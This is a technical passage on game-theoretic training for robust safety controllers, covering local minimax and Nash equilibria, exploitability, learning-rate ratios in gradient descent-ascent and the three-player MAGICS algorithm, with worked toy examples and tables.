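The payoff J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 has a strict local minimax equilibrium at the origin that is not a Nash equilibrium. The adversary's best reply to θ is ψ = −2θ, which leaves a payoff of −θ²/2, so a controller that expects this reply stays at θ = 0. But J curves upward in θ, so if the adversary stayed fixed at ψ = 0, the controller could raise its payoff to 0.5 by moving to θ = 1. Once the adversary replies with ψ = −2, J falls to −0.5.

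The same tests sort the small games from the previous section. All four have their stationary point at the origin.

| Payoff J | a | c | a − b²/c | Strict local Nash | Strict local minimax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θψ − 0.05θ² + 0.05ψ² | −0.1 | 0.1 | −10.1 | yes | yes |
| θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | no | yes |
| −1.5θ² + 2θψ − 0.5ψ² | −3 | −1 | 1 | no | no |
| θψ | 0 | 0 | undefined | no | no |

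Every strict local Nash equilibrium is also a strict local minimax equilibrium. If a is negative and c is positive, then b²/c is at least zero, so a − b²/c is also negative. Fiez and colleagues prove the same for matrices, and Jin and colleagues show that every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, even if it isn't strict.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is not always a Nash equilibrium, even outside contrived examples. Fiez and colleagues trained pairs of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Some runs ended at points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and the networks performed well there. An algorithm designed to accept only Nash equilibria would have rejected these solutions.

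### A reversed sign in the MAGICS paper

Wang and colleagues state the third condition using a larger matrix, whose top row is −∇²θJ and −∇θψJ and whose bottom row is ∇ψθJ and ∇²ψJ. They take its *Schur complement*, which is what remains of the top-left block after eliminating the adversary's parameters. The Schur complement is the matrix in condition 3 with its sign reversed, so it should be positive definite, but they write "negative definite".

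*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) confirms the correction. Its leader minimizes, but translating its payoff into the convention used here gives the same matrix, and it requires a positive Schur complement. The printed version would also wrongly reject the origin of J = −θ² + ψ², where both players are at their best, and accept the origin of J = θ² + ψ², where the controller is at its worst.

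This is almost certainly a misprint, since the MAGICS convergence proof builds on Fiez and Ratliff's theorem. The proof has another slip in assuming that ∇²θJ is negative definite. That is the Nash condition, and the example θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 doesn't meet it. The assumption looks unnecessary, because most of the proof relies on a lemma about the two actors that requires only the weaker minimax condition.

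### Solutions that the tests miss

In the penalty game, J = θψ (last row of the table), the origin is a Nash equilibrium but fails the strict tests because J has no curvature in ψ. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies solutions of this kind.

Relaxing the second condition to allow zero curvature would admit some points that are not solutions. For example, J = θψ − ψ⁴ has the same first and second derivatives at the origin as θψ. But if the controller stays at 0, the adversary can lower the payoff by moving in either direction, so the origin is not a solution. Tests based only on first and second derivatives cannot distinguish these two games at the origin, so Hu and Simchi-Levi also compare payoff values directly.

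It is unclear how much this matters in practice. According to Fiez and Ratliff, every local Stackelberg equilibrium passes the strict tests in almost all smooth zero-sum games, so the penalty game is an exception. But payoffs produced by neural networks have particular structure, so they may be exceptions too. In some networks, you can scale up one layer's weights and scale down the next layer's without changing any output. If the adversary's network allows this, J is flat in that direction and ∇²ψJ cannot be positive definite anywhere.

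Parameters that pass the tests may also stop being an equilibrium if the simulator is slightly wrong. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* that an equilibrium stays exactly where it is under every small change to the payoff gradients only if it is at a corner of the set of allowed choices, where each player would lose by moving in any available direction. An equilibrium with zero gradients will generally shift, although a strict one shifts only a little if the change is small and smooth.

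### One choice of weights, or a choice in every state

The Isaacs equation describes a different game from the one in the three conditions, because its adversary responds anew to the control in each state. Its solution is a *feedback Stackelberg equilibrium*, an idea that *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) attributes to Simaan and Cruz, who solved a single-move game at each stage, working backwards from the end. The follower responds to the leader's action at that moment "rather than her whole strategy" (*Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games*, 2024).

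In MAGICS, the controller chooses θ, which determines its entire policy, and the adversary responds with an entire policy of its own. The payoff J averages over many states. Wang and colleagues say that their local equilibrium is in general not a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, though the two can coincide in special cases. Yet they list convergence to a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium among their contributions.

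The two games would be close if the networks could represent any policy and the controller never acted at random, because an adversary that knew the controller's policy and saw the state could work out the control. Real networks are limited, and a limited adversary can make a controller look safer than it is. In the one-dimensional system from the first section, with a disturbance bound of 0.4, failure is unavoidable from both x = 0.65 and x = −0.65. Suppose the adversary's network can only apply the same push in every state. A push of +0.4 causes failure from 0.65, but from −0.65 it helps the controller back towards the middle. Whichever push the adversary chooses, one of these two unsafe starts appears safe.

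Randomness also weakens the adversary. During MAGICS training, the controller's network samples its action at random, and the adversary's network cannot react to that action because it receives only the state.

The difference matters in practice for a safety filter, because it has to evaluate controls from a task policy the adversary never trained against. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) freezes the critic after training, then trains a copy of the adversary further on states and controls sampled from a varied family of policies. The copy receives both the state and the control, and learns to find the worst disturbance for each pair. This brings it closer to the adversary in the Isaacs equation, but its accuracy is still limited by the critic's.

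*The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (2024) points out that state-by-state solutions may not exist, because the follower's best reply can jump as the leader's action changes, leaving the leader with no best action. In a zero-sum game with a continuous value function, the jump doesn't cause this problem, because the leader gets the same value from both replies at the point where it happens.

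### Exploitability

All the local definitions share a weakness, which is that a real disturbance need not stay near the one the controller trained against. *Exploitability* measures the damage. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, define it as the gap between the value of the game, V*, and what a policy gets against its worst opponent:

exploitability of θ = V* − min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)

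It is never negative, and it is zero for a controller that is part of a global Nash equilibrium.

A local equilibrium can have a large exploitability. Suppose that a robot can lean left or right by an amount θ and the adversary can shove it from the left (negative ψ) or the right (positive ψ), with ψ between −4 and 4. Let the safety margin be

J = 1.5 + cos ψ − 0.2θψ − 0.2θ²

which adapts a function from Jin and colleagues. If the robot stands upright, at θ = 0, the worst shoves are ψ = π and ψ = −π, and both leave a margin of 0.5. Leaning either way makes one of them more damaging, so the controller can't guarantee more than 0.5. An adversary that tosses a coin between the two shoves can hold any controller to an average of 0.5, so V* is 0.5.

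If training begins with an adversary that shoves from the right, the controller learns to lean to θ ≈ −1.43 and the adversary settles at ψ ≈ 2.85. Both gradients are zero there, ∇²θJ is −0.4 and ∇²ψJ is about 0.96, so the pair is a strict local Nash equilibrium, a stronger condition than the minimax tests require. The margin in training is 0.95, nearly twice the 0.5 that the best controller can guarantee. But a shove from the left, at ψ ≈ −3.43, reduces the margin to −0.84, and the robot falls. The exploitability is 0.5 + 0.84 = 1.34.

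The adversary is unlikely to find this shove by small steps, because it would first have to pass through choices that raise the margin as high as 2.13.

The best controller, the upright one, fails the tests. Against a shove of π alone, its gradient is −0.63, so training would make it start to lean, and against −π it would lean the other way. Jin and colleagues prove that in games with an order of play, a global solution may not be a local one, or even stationary, whereas in ordinary optimization a global optimum is always a local one. Safety problems seem especially prone to this, since a good controller often has to balance several equally bad threats, and a single adversary network with fixed weights may represent only one of them.

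Exploitability figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. *ApproxED* (2023) uses another common definition, the amount that players can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. At the leaning equilibrium, the controller can gain nothing and the adversary can gain 0.95 + 0.84 = 1.79.

The value V* also depends on what the adversary can see. In the game θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4, let θ lie between −1 and 1 and ψ between −2 and 2. If the adversary must commit before the controller tosses a coin to choose between θ = 1 and θ = −1, the controller secures an average of at least 0.5, and θ = 0 has an exploitability of 0.5. If the adversary sees the result of the toss first, randomizing does not help, and both V* and the exploitability of θ = 0 are 0. The second case matches worst-case safety.

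In large games, finding the most damaging opponent exactly is intractable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead uses search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent against the fixed policy. This opponent learned to exploit an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Such a test gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger opponent might do more damage.

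## Letting the adversary learn faster

Exploitability measures a controller once training is over. Training still has to reach a solution, and plain gradient descent-ascent can circle a true solution or settle on a false one. The cheapest remedy keeps both gradients as they are and gives the adversary a larger learning rate:

θ ← θ + η ∂J/∂θ

ψ ← ψ − τη ∂J/∂ψ

The *timescale separation* τ is the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the controller's. ISAACS gets an effect similar to raising this ratio by updating its controller only once every τ steps.

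### Why the adversary should be the faster learner

The controller leads, so it should increase φ(θ), the payoff after the adversary's best reply. Its ordinary gradient ∂J/∂θ leaves out the term (dψ/dθ) ∂J/∂ψ, which accounts for the adversary's response. But if the adversary is at its best reply, ∂J/∂ψ is zero, so the missing term is zero too. The ordinary gradient then equals the gradient of φ, a result known as Danskin's theorem.

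The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to motivate a faster adversary. The direct approach is to let the adversary take T steps towards its best reply before each controller step, which requires T + 1 gradient computations per controller update. A single adversary step that is T times as long has nearly the same effect and requires far fewer. The textbook presents the theorem only as motivation, because the theorem assumes that the adversary has a single best reply to every θ, and with neural networks there may be many.

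### Reading stability from eigenvalues

When the steps are very small, training follows a smooth path, and differential equations describe it:

dθ/dt = ∂J/∂θ

dψ/dt = −τ ∂J/∂ψ

Suppose again that each player has one parameter and that, near a stationary point, J ≈ J* + ½aθ² + bθψ + ½cψ², with θ and ψ measured from that point. The equations become

dθ/dt = aθ + bψ

dψ/dt = −τbθ − τcψ

The four coefficients form a matrix, the *Jacobian* of the training process. Its two eigenvalues, which may be complex, determine how a small displacement from the point changes during training. Their real parts give the rate at which the displacement grows or shrinks, and their imaginary parts give the speed at which it circles the point. If both real parts are negative, the point is *stable*, meaning that training converges to it whenever it starts close enough.

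For a two-by-two matrix, both real parts are negative exactly when the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive. Here

trace = a − τc

determinant = τ(b² − ac)

Changing τ, the ratio of learning rates, can change the sign of the trace but not the sign of the determinant, so it can make a point stable or unstable without moving it.

### A solution that equal learning rates miss

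The game J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 has a strict local minimax equilibrium at the origin that is not a Nash equilibrium. If τ is the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the agent's, the Jacobian of the gradient dynamics has trace 1 − τ/2 and determinant τ/2, so the origin is stable only if τ is greater than 2.

Only the adversary's response keeps the controller at zero, but when both learn at the same rate, that response comes too late and the two spiral outwards. The table gives the average change in their distance from the origin when η is 0.1, and the largest η for which training converges.

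| τ | Eigenvalues | Change in distance per step, η = 0.1 | Largest usable η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | +2.7% | none |
| 2 | ±i | +0.5% | none |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | −4.1% | 0.50 |
| 12 | −2 and −3 | −20% | 0.67 |
| 40 | −1.12 and −17.9 | −11% | 0.11 |
| 50 | −1.09 and −22.9 | +29% | 0.09 |

At τ = 2 the smooth path is a closed loop, and any positive step size turns it into a slow outward spiral. Above about τ = 11.7 the eigenvalues have no imaginary part, so the players stop circling. The adversary moves quickly to its best reply, ψ = −2θ, and both players then move along that line to the origin. Training fails again at τ = 50, this time because the adversary's steps are so long that it overshoots its best reply by more each time.

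### A false solution that a faster adversary escapes

If we reverse the sign of that payoff and the direction in which we measure ψ, we get J = −θ²/2 + θψ − ψ²/4. The trace is now −1 + τ/2, and the determinant is still τ/2. The origin is stable and training converges to it whenever the adversary learns less than twice as fast as the controller.

This is false convergence. With the controller at 0, the payoff is −ψ²/4, so ψ = 0 is the adversary's mildest possible choice. When τ is above 2, the trace is positive and training moves away from the origin.

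This toy game has no true solution, but Fiez and Ratliff built a game with two parameters per player that has both a false solution at the origin and a strict local Nash equilibrium nearby. They ran descent-ascent from the same start with several values of τ. At 0.75 it converged to the false solution, at 2 it circled that point, and at 5 and 12 it went to the Nash equilibrium.

### The two thresholds

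Both examples follow from a general rule, which is easy to prove when each player has one parameter. The trace is negative only if a < τc. At a strict local minimax equilibrium, c and the determinant are both positive, so the point is stable whenever τ exceeds a/c. If c is negative, the condition a < τc fails once τ is large enough, and the point is then unstable. In the remaining case, c is positive but the controller is at a minimum of φ, so the determinant is negative and the point is unstable at every τ.

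In two theorems, Fiez and Ratliff proved the rule for any number of parameters. They call a stationary point regular if neither ∇²ψJ nor the matrix in the third equilibrium test has a zero eigenvalue.

1. For a regular stationary point, there is a finite number τ* such that the point is stable for every τ above τ* if and only if the point is a strict local minimax equilibrium.
2. If a stationary point is stable at equal learning rates but is not a strict local minimax equilibrium, there is a finite number τ₀ such that the point is unstable for every τ above τ₀.

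In the two quadratic games, τ* and τ₀ are both 2. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, τ* is zero because each player's own curvature is enough to make the equilibrium stable.

Jin and colleagues had shown that, as τ goes to infinity, the stable points of descent-ascent are the strict local minimax equilibria, up to some degenerate cases. But no program can run with an infinite ratio, and they also showed that no single finite τ works for all games. For any fixed ratio, some game has a true solution that is unstable, and another has a false solution that is stable. For example, J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/200 needs a τ above 100. This is compatible with the theorems of Fiez and Ratliff, where the game is fixed first and the ratio is then chosen to be large enough for it.

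Fiez and Ratliff trace the infinite limit, which predates both papers, to control theory. Engineers in that field had long studied systems with a fast part and a slow part, such as a robot arm whose electric currents settle much faster than its joints move.

### How to find τ*

Eigenvalues move continuously as τ changes, so a stable point can become unstable only when an eigenvalue's real part reaches zero. Such an eigenvalue is either zero or one of a pair ±iω, so two eigenvalues (or one counted twice) add up to zero. Fiez and Ratliff therefore build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are all the sums of two eigenvalues of the Jacobian. The determinant of this matrix is zero whenever an eigenvalue of the Jacobian has zero real part. Control theorists call a function with this property a *guard map*.

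For J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4, the sums are 2λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂ and 2λ₂. Their product is four times the determinant of the Jacobian times its trace, which equals 2τ − τ². For positive τ, this is zero only at τ = 2.

With more parameters, the guard map is a longer polynomial in τ. The point is stable for very large τ and stays stable as τ decreases until τ reaches the polynomial's largest positive root, so that root is τ*. If there is no positive root, τ* is zero. The roots are the eigenvalues of a matrix with one row for each pairing of a controller parameter with an adversary parameter. This gives the exact threshold, as Fiez and Ratliff confirmed on their test games. Their formula for τ₀ is looser, since a false solution may become unstable well before τ reaches τ₀.

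This calculation is infeasible for neural networks. With two actors of 10,000 parameters each, it would require a matrix with 100 million rows. The entries also depend on the second derivatives of J at the equilibrium, which training is supposed to find.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022) give a simpler bound in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*. Let L be an upper bound on the size of each block of second derivatives at the equilibrium, and let μ be the smallest curvature of J in the adversary's parameters. The *condition number* is κ = L/μ. Li and colleagues prove that any τ above κ is enough if the step size is small. They also prove that no smaller bound works in general, because for every κ ≥ 2 there is a game in which training fails whenever τ ≤ κ. Their example with L = 1 and μ = ½ is the game θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4, with the sign of ψ reversed.

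This bound also depends on the curvature at the unknown solution. If J is flat in some direction of the adversary's parameters, μ is zero and κ is infinite, so the theorem gives no usable ratio.

### A game that no ratio cures

In the penalty game, J = θψ, the trace is zero and the determinant is τ. The eigenvalues are ±i√τ, so the players circle the solution at every τ, and speeding up the adversary only makes them circle faster. With finite steps of size η they spiral outwards, and their squared distance from the solution (with one axis rescaled) grows by a factor of 1 + η²τ per step. At η = 0.1, that is 1% per step for τ = 1 and 4% for τ = 4.

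The theorems don't cover this game because its equilibrium isn't strict. When the goalkeeper stands in the middle, the kicker is indifferent between the two sides, so he has no single best reply to settle on, however quickly he learns.

A small penalty on the kicker for favouring either side removes the problem. The payoff becomes J = θψ + ½μψ² with μ > 0, the trace becomes −τμ, and the origin is stable for every positive τ. Fiez and Ratliff studied a version of this game with μ = 0.3. The players still circled a little at τ = 8 and not at τ = 16, but they converged faster at τ = 8, so some circling is no reason to raise τ further.

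The penalty does not change the solution of this game, but in a safety problem, a penalty on strong disturbances could. The controller would then train against a weaker adversary than the disturbance bound allows.

### Starting further away

The theorems are about *local convergence*, so they apply only if training starts close enough to the equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff warn that the region that counts as close enough could be arbitrarily small, and that descent-ascent may still cycle outside it. A faster adversary can even cause harm before training reaches a solution, as it sometimes did in the linear control problems that Zhang and colleagues studied.

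The ratio of learning rates can also determine which equilibrium training reaches. Fiez and Ratliff simulated one game that has several equilibria. From the point (−10, −2), equal learning rates led to an equilibrium at about (10.6, −9.0), while the larger ratios they tried led to one much closer to the starting point, at about (−11.0, −11.0). From some other starting points, training had not reached any equilibrium after 75,000 steps.

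Proving convergence from distant starts requires assumptions about the whole payoff, not just its shape near a solution. A common assumption is that J curves upward in ψ by at least some fixed amount everywhere, so the adversary has exactly one best reply to each θ. (Papers in which the second player maximizes call this *strong concavity*.) According to Li and colleagues, Lin, Jin and Jordan showed that descent-ascent then reaches an approximately stationary point if τ is of the order of κ², which can be far larger than the κ needed near a solution.

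The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition* is weaker. For some fixed μ > 0, it requires

½ ‖∇ψJ(θ, ψ)‖² ≥ μ (J(θ, ψ) − φ(θ)) for every θ and ψ

The bracket on the right is the amount by which the adversary could still lower the payoff. While that amount is above zero, the adversary's gradient can't vanish, so it never gets stuck at a hilltop or in a shallow valley, though it may have many equally good replies. *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classic Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (2021), by Fiez, Ratliff and three co-authors, proves that under either condition, descent-ascent with enough timescale separation converges to strict local minimax equilibria from almost any start. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) extends this kind of condition to games with any number of players.

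Safety problems can easily violate both conditions. In the leaning robot example, the adversary's gradient is zero at a shove that is not its most damaging one. That point is a strict local Nash equilibrium, which makes it stable at every τ, so a faster adversary stays stuck there too.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the policies are simple. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) studies a leader-follower game for learning from preferences, with policies stored as tables rather than networks. It adds a regularizing term that makes the equilibrium unique, and proves that the policies themselves converge to it, not just their average. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the follower the larger step size. The shape of its payoff means the average policy would converge even with equal step sizes, but it uses unequal ones partly because they have guarantees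 in less well-behaved games.

### The price of a large ratio

Choosing a very large τ to be safe when τ* is unknown slows the controller's learning, as the table shows. In that game the adversary overshoots when its step size τη is much above 4, so a larger τ forces a smaller η. The larger τ doesn't make up for these smaller steps, because the slower eigenvalue approaches −1, the curvature of φ, as τ grows. The controller can't climb any faster than that, however good the adversary's replies are.

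The number of training steps therefore rises roughly in proportion to τ. Li and colleagues prove that this holds in general once τ is at least 2κ. In their tests on randomly generated quadratic games with κ = 100, setting τ to 2κ, or 200, worked well. With τ at 20,000, the controller hardly moved for the first thousand steps of one game while the adversary caught up. A τ far below 200 converged fastest in that game but diverged in another.

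A large τ requires even more computation when gradients are noisy, as they are in reinforcement learning, which estimates them from a limited number of simulated steps. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. The bound grows as τ³, so doubling τ could require eight times as many samples. If the payoff is exactly quadratic, the bound grows as τ². They don't know whether the τ³ bound can be improved.

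Fiez and Ratliff prove that training with a fixed ratio converges locally even when gradients are noisy, if the errors average to zero and the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule. The 2019 method of Fiez and colleagues needed the ratio to grow without limit during training, which tends to stall progress in practice because the faster player settles too quickly. A learned critic makes systematic errors, which don't average to zero, so its learning has to be treated separately. MAGICS does this by making the critic a third player.

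Buchanan and colleagues describe what practitioners do when they don't know τ*. Some set the two learning rates equal and use an optimizer such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, hoping it will find a workable balance. Others set the ratio to a huge constant, such as a million, or let it grow during training. In the game from the table, a ratio of a million would force η below about 0.000004.

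### Early experiments with image generators

The first large tests of timescale separation were in image generation. In a *generative adversarial network*, the generator, which produces images, is the leader, like the controller, and the discriminator, which evaluates them, is the follower. Fiez and Ratliff kept the generator's learning rate fixed and tested four values of τ, with three training runs for each. The scores below measure how far the generated images are from real ones after 300,000 updates, so lower is better.

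| τ | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.4 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.5 | 5.21 |

Most of the gain came from doubling the discriminator's learning rate, and by τ = 8 the scores were getting worse again. This fits the theory, although the experiments used an adaptive optimizer and a payoff that was not exactly zero-sum, neither of which the theorems strictly cover. With another type of generator, however, Li and colleagues found that training converged fastest when the rates were equal. Cutting the generator's rate to a tenth or a hundredth slowed training and left the final images further from the real ones.

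## MAGICS: treating the critic as a third player

The theorems about a faster adversary assume that the payoff J is a fixed function of the two players' parameters. In deep reinforcement learning it isn't, because both actors follow the gradient of the critic's estimate, and the critic learns from the games they play. Each critic update changes the game between the actors, and their updates change the values the critic has to estimate. A ratio of learning rates that makes an equilibrium stable under the current critic may be too small after the critic changes, and the equilibrium itself will have moved.

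MAGICS (Minimax Actors Guided by Implicit Critic Stackelberg) treats the critic as a third player. Wang and colleagues include the critic's parameters ω in the payoff, J(ω, θ, ψ), and have the critic minimize a second function, L(ω, θ, ψ), which measures its prediction error. This makes the game *general-sum*. The controller and the adversary still have exactly opposite objectives, but the critic's objective is neither the same as nor the opposite of either one.

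### The single-agent precursor

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) had already treated ordinary reinforcement learning, with one actor and no adversary, as a game of this kind. Either the actor or the critic is the leader, and its update uses the total derivative, which includes the other network's response. The follower uses its plain gradient.

The paper's smallest example has a single decision θ between −1 and 1. The true reward is −θ²/5, so the best decision is θ = 0. The critic estimates the reward as ωθ, a straight line with adjustable slope ω. The actor therefore maximizes J = ωθ, and the critic minimizes L = (ωθ + θ²/5)².

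With plain gradients, the actor moves right when ω is positive and left when it is negative. Suppose ω starts positive. The actor moves right, where the reward is negative, and the critic's updates push ω below zero. The actor turns back, but ω is still negative when θ reaches zero, so the actor continues left until the critic pushes ω back above zero and the actor turns right again. In the plots by Zheng and colleagues, θ and ω cycle heavily before reaching the solution at θ = ω = 0.

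For any θ, the critic's error is zero at ω = −θ/5. An actor that leads takes this response into account, so its total derivative is

dJ/dθ = ω + (dω/dθ) θ = −θ/5 − θ/5 = −2θ/5

which is exactly the slope of the true reward. The plain gradient at the same point is only half as steep. With the total derivative, the cycling in the plots disappears.

On simulated control tasks, the algorithms with a leading actor did at least as well as the plain versions in every test, and often much better. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, a leading-actor algorithm that took one critic step per actor step beat a plain algorithm that took 80. The gains were smaller for soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the actor for acting somewhat randomly. Zheng and colleagues suggest this bonus already makes the game better behaved.

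### Why the critic leads in MAGICS

In MAGICS, the critic moves first, the controller second and the adversary last:

1. ω minimizes L(ω, θ, ψ), given how both actors will respond.
2. θ maximizes J(ω, θ, ψ), given ω and the adversary's best reply.
3. ψ minimizes J(ω, θ, ψ), given ω and θ.

Wang and colleagues treat the controller and the adversary as the primary players, with the critic evaluating their play. The adversary goes last to keep the second-mover advantage it has in the Isaacs equation.

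This order also makes the mathematics easier. Once ω is fixed, the two actors play a zero-sum game, and the theorems of Fiez and Ratliff apply to it. If the controller led and the critic followed, the inner game would involve both L and J and would not be zero-sum.

The evidence from single-agent learning favours the opposite order. Wherever Zheng and colleagues tried both, a leading actor did better than a leading critic. Their explanation is that the critic's loss is a squared error, which usually has a clear minimum for a follower to find, while the actor's objective is often close to linear. In their small example, J = ωθ is linear in θ, so the actor's best reply jumps from one end of the range to the other as ω changes sign, and a leading critic would have no derivative to use.

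But these tests had no adversary. Also, with one of the algorithms, a leading critic did better overall than plain training on every task except a simulated walker.

### Two versions of the losses

Wang and colleagues build MAGICS on two standard algorithms. *Advantage actor-critic* (A2C) is *on-policy*, which means that it learns only from games that the current policies have just played. Its critic estimates the value V of a state:

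L = E[ (Vω(x) − Vπ(x))² ]

J = E[ r(x₀, u₀, d₀) + Vω(x₁) ]

Here E is an average over the games, r is the reward for one step, and Vπ(x) is the true value of state x under the current pair of policies. Nobody knows Vπ exactly, so the program estimates it from the rewards that follow x and the critic's values for later states. The payoff J is the first reward plus the critic's estimate of the rewards after it.

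*Soft actor-critic* (SAC) is *off-policy*. It also learns from old games in the replay buffer. Its critic estimates the value Q of a state together with both actions, and consists of two networks with parameters ω₁ and ω₂:

L = E[ (Qω₁(x, u, d) − r − γ Qω₂(x′, u′, d′))² ]

J = E[ min over i of Qωᵢ(x, ũ, d̃) − ηᵤ log πᵤ(ũ|x) + η_d log π_d(d̃|x) ]

The average now runs over stored records. The actions u and d come from the record, while u′, d′, ũ and d̃ are fresh samples from the current actors. The smaller of the two Q values guards against estimates that are too high. The logarithms reward randomness on both sides. The more a policy spreads its choices, the lower the logarithm of its probabilities tends to be, which raises J for the controller and lowers it for the adversary. The constants ηᵤ and η_d set the strength of these bonuses. (The published formula also subtracts a fixed target from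 each logarithm, which does not affect the gradients in θ and ψ.)

The critic's error depends on the actors in both versions. In A2C, changing the policies changes the true value Vπ and the states visited during the games. In SAC, the stored records don't change, so the actors affect L only through the next actions u′ and d′ in the target.

### The critic's Stackelberg gradient

A plain critic descends ∇ωL, which treats both actors as fixed. A leading critic also needs to know how far the actors will move when ω changes. Suppose that, for a given ω, they have settled at an equilibrium θ\*(ω), ψ\*(ω). Both of their gradients are then zero:

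∇θJ(ω, θ\*(ω), ψ\*(ω)) = 0

∇ψJ(ω, θ\*(ω), ψ\*(ω)) = 0

If the actors settle again after a small change in ω, both gradients return to zero, so the derivative of each left-hand side with respect to ω must also be zero:

∇θωJ + ∇²θJ (dθ\*/dω) + ∇θψJ (dψ\*/dω) = 0

∇ψωJ + ∇ψθJ (dθ\*/dω) + ∇²ψJ (dψ\*/dω) = 0

These are linear equations for the two unknown responses. Let h₁ be the stack of the first terms, ∇θωJ and ∇ψωJ, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of J in θ and ψ. The solution is −H⁻¹h₁. By the chain rule, the total derivative of the critic's loss is

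DωL = ∇ωL − h₁ᵀ H⁻¹ h₂

where h₂ is the stack of ∇θL and ∇ψL. This is the critic's *Stackelberg gradient*. Each factor in the correction has its own job:

- h₁ measures how strongly a change in the critic pushes on each actor's gradient.
- H⁻¹ converts that push into the distance that the actors move before they settle again, including their reactions to each other.
- h₂ measures how much the critic's error changes when the actors move.

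The method is called implicit differentiation because it finds the slope of the actors' response without a formula for the response itself. It works if H is invertible, which is guaranteed at a strict local minimax equilibrium because the second and third tests rule out a zero eigenvalue. The ratio τ doesn't appear in the formula because it affects how the actors reach their equilibrium but not where the equilibrium is.

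The derivation treats the controller and adversary as simultaneous followers, although the controller moves before the adversary in the three-level game. This simplification is harmless because, by Danskin's theorem, the controller's total derivative equals its plain gradient when the adversary plays its best reply.

### A critic that chases a moving target

A game with three numbers illustrates what the correction can do. Take the earlier payoff θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 and let the critic tilt it:

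J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 + ωθ

For a fixed ω, the actors settle at θ = ω and ψ = −2ω, provided the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the controller. Suppose ω is also the critic's estimate of a quantity whose true value is 1 − ψ, so the critic's loss is L = ½(ω + ψ − 1)².

At ω = θ = ψ = 0, the estimate is 0 and the true value is 1. The plain gradient ∇ωL is −1, so a plain critic raises its estimate. As ω rises, the actors respond and ψ falls by twice as much. The true value rises to 1 + 2ω, so it is 3 when the estimate reaches 1.

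The Stackelberg gradient uses h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, −1). The matrix H has rows (1, 1) and (1, ½), and its inverse has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −2). The product h₁ᵀH⁻¹h₂ is −2, so DωL = −1 + 2 = +1. The critic should therefore lower its estimate. The true value then falls twice as fast as the estimate, and the two become equal at −1.

The table follows both critics with a step size of 0.1, if the actors settle fully between critic steps.

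| Critic step | Plain critic: estimate | Plain critic: truth | Stackelberg critic: estimate | Stackelberg critic: truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 4.19 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 12.45 | −0.88 | −0.76 |
| 50 | 116.39 | 233.78 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The coupling in this example is deliberately strong. If the true value changed by less than one unit for each unit change in the estimate, the plain critic would also converge.

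A leading critic minimizes its error after the actors have responded, which can differ from predicting their current play as well as possible. If the critic can bring its error to zero, as it can here, then ∇ωL and h₂ are both zero there, and the difference disappears. Otherwise, training may settle where ∇ωL is not zero. The critic could then fit the current play more closely, but the actors' response would cancel the improvement.

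### The algorithm line by line

The program starts with initial values for ω, θ and ψ, a schedule of learning rates for the critic (αᶜ) and for the controller (αᵘ), and the ratio τ. It then works as follows:

1. Set the step counter i to zero.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 5 until training has converged. In practice, this means until the sizes of DωL, ∇θJ and ∇ψJ have all fallen below small thresholds.
3. Update the critic: ω ← ω − αᶜ DωL(ω, θ, ψ).
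4. Update the actors by gradient descent-ascent: θ ← θ + αᵘ ∇θJ and ψ ← ψ − τ αᵘ ∇ψJ.
5. Add one to i.

Line 3 uses the current θ and ψ, but the formula for DωL assumes the actors have settled. The formula is therefore accurate only if the actors keep up with the critic, so the critic has to learn slowly.

Line 4 is ambiguous. It calls a separate procedure that loops "while not converged". Read literally, this means the actors would train to convergence after every critic step. But in the convergence analysis, each actor takes only one step per critic step, which requires far less computation.

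The program has to estimate all the derivatives from samples. For SAC, software for automatic differentiation can do this directly, with data from the replay buffer and, where necessary, from resetting the simulator. A2C needs a special formula for ∇θL, because θ affects the true value Vπ through the whole course of a game. The derivative of (Vω − Vπ)² with respect to Vπ is 2(Vπ − Vω), and a standard result in reinforcement learning, the *policy gradient theorem*, gives the derivative of Vπ with respect to θ. Together they give

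∇θL = E[ 2 (Vπ(x₀) − Vω(x₀)) Σₜ γᵗ ∇θ log πᵤ(uₜ|xₜ) Qπ(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ) ]

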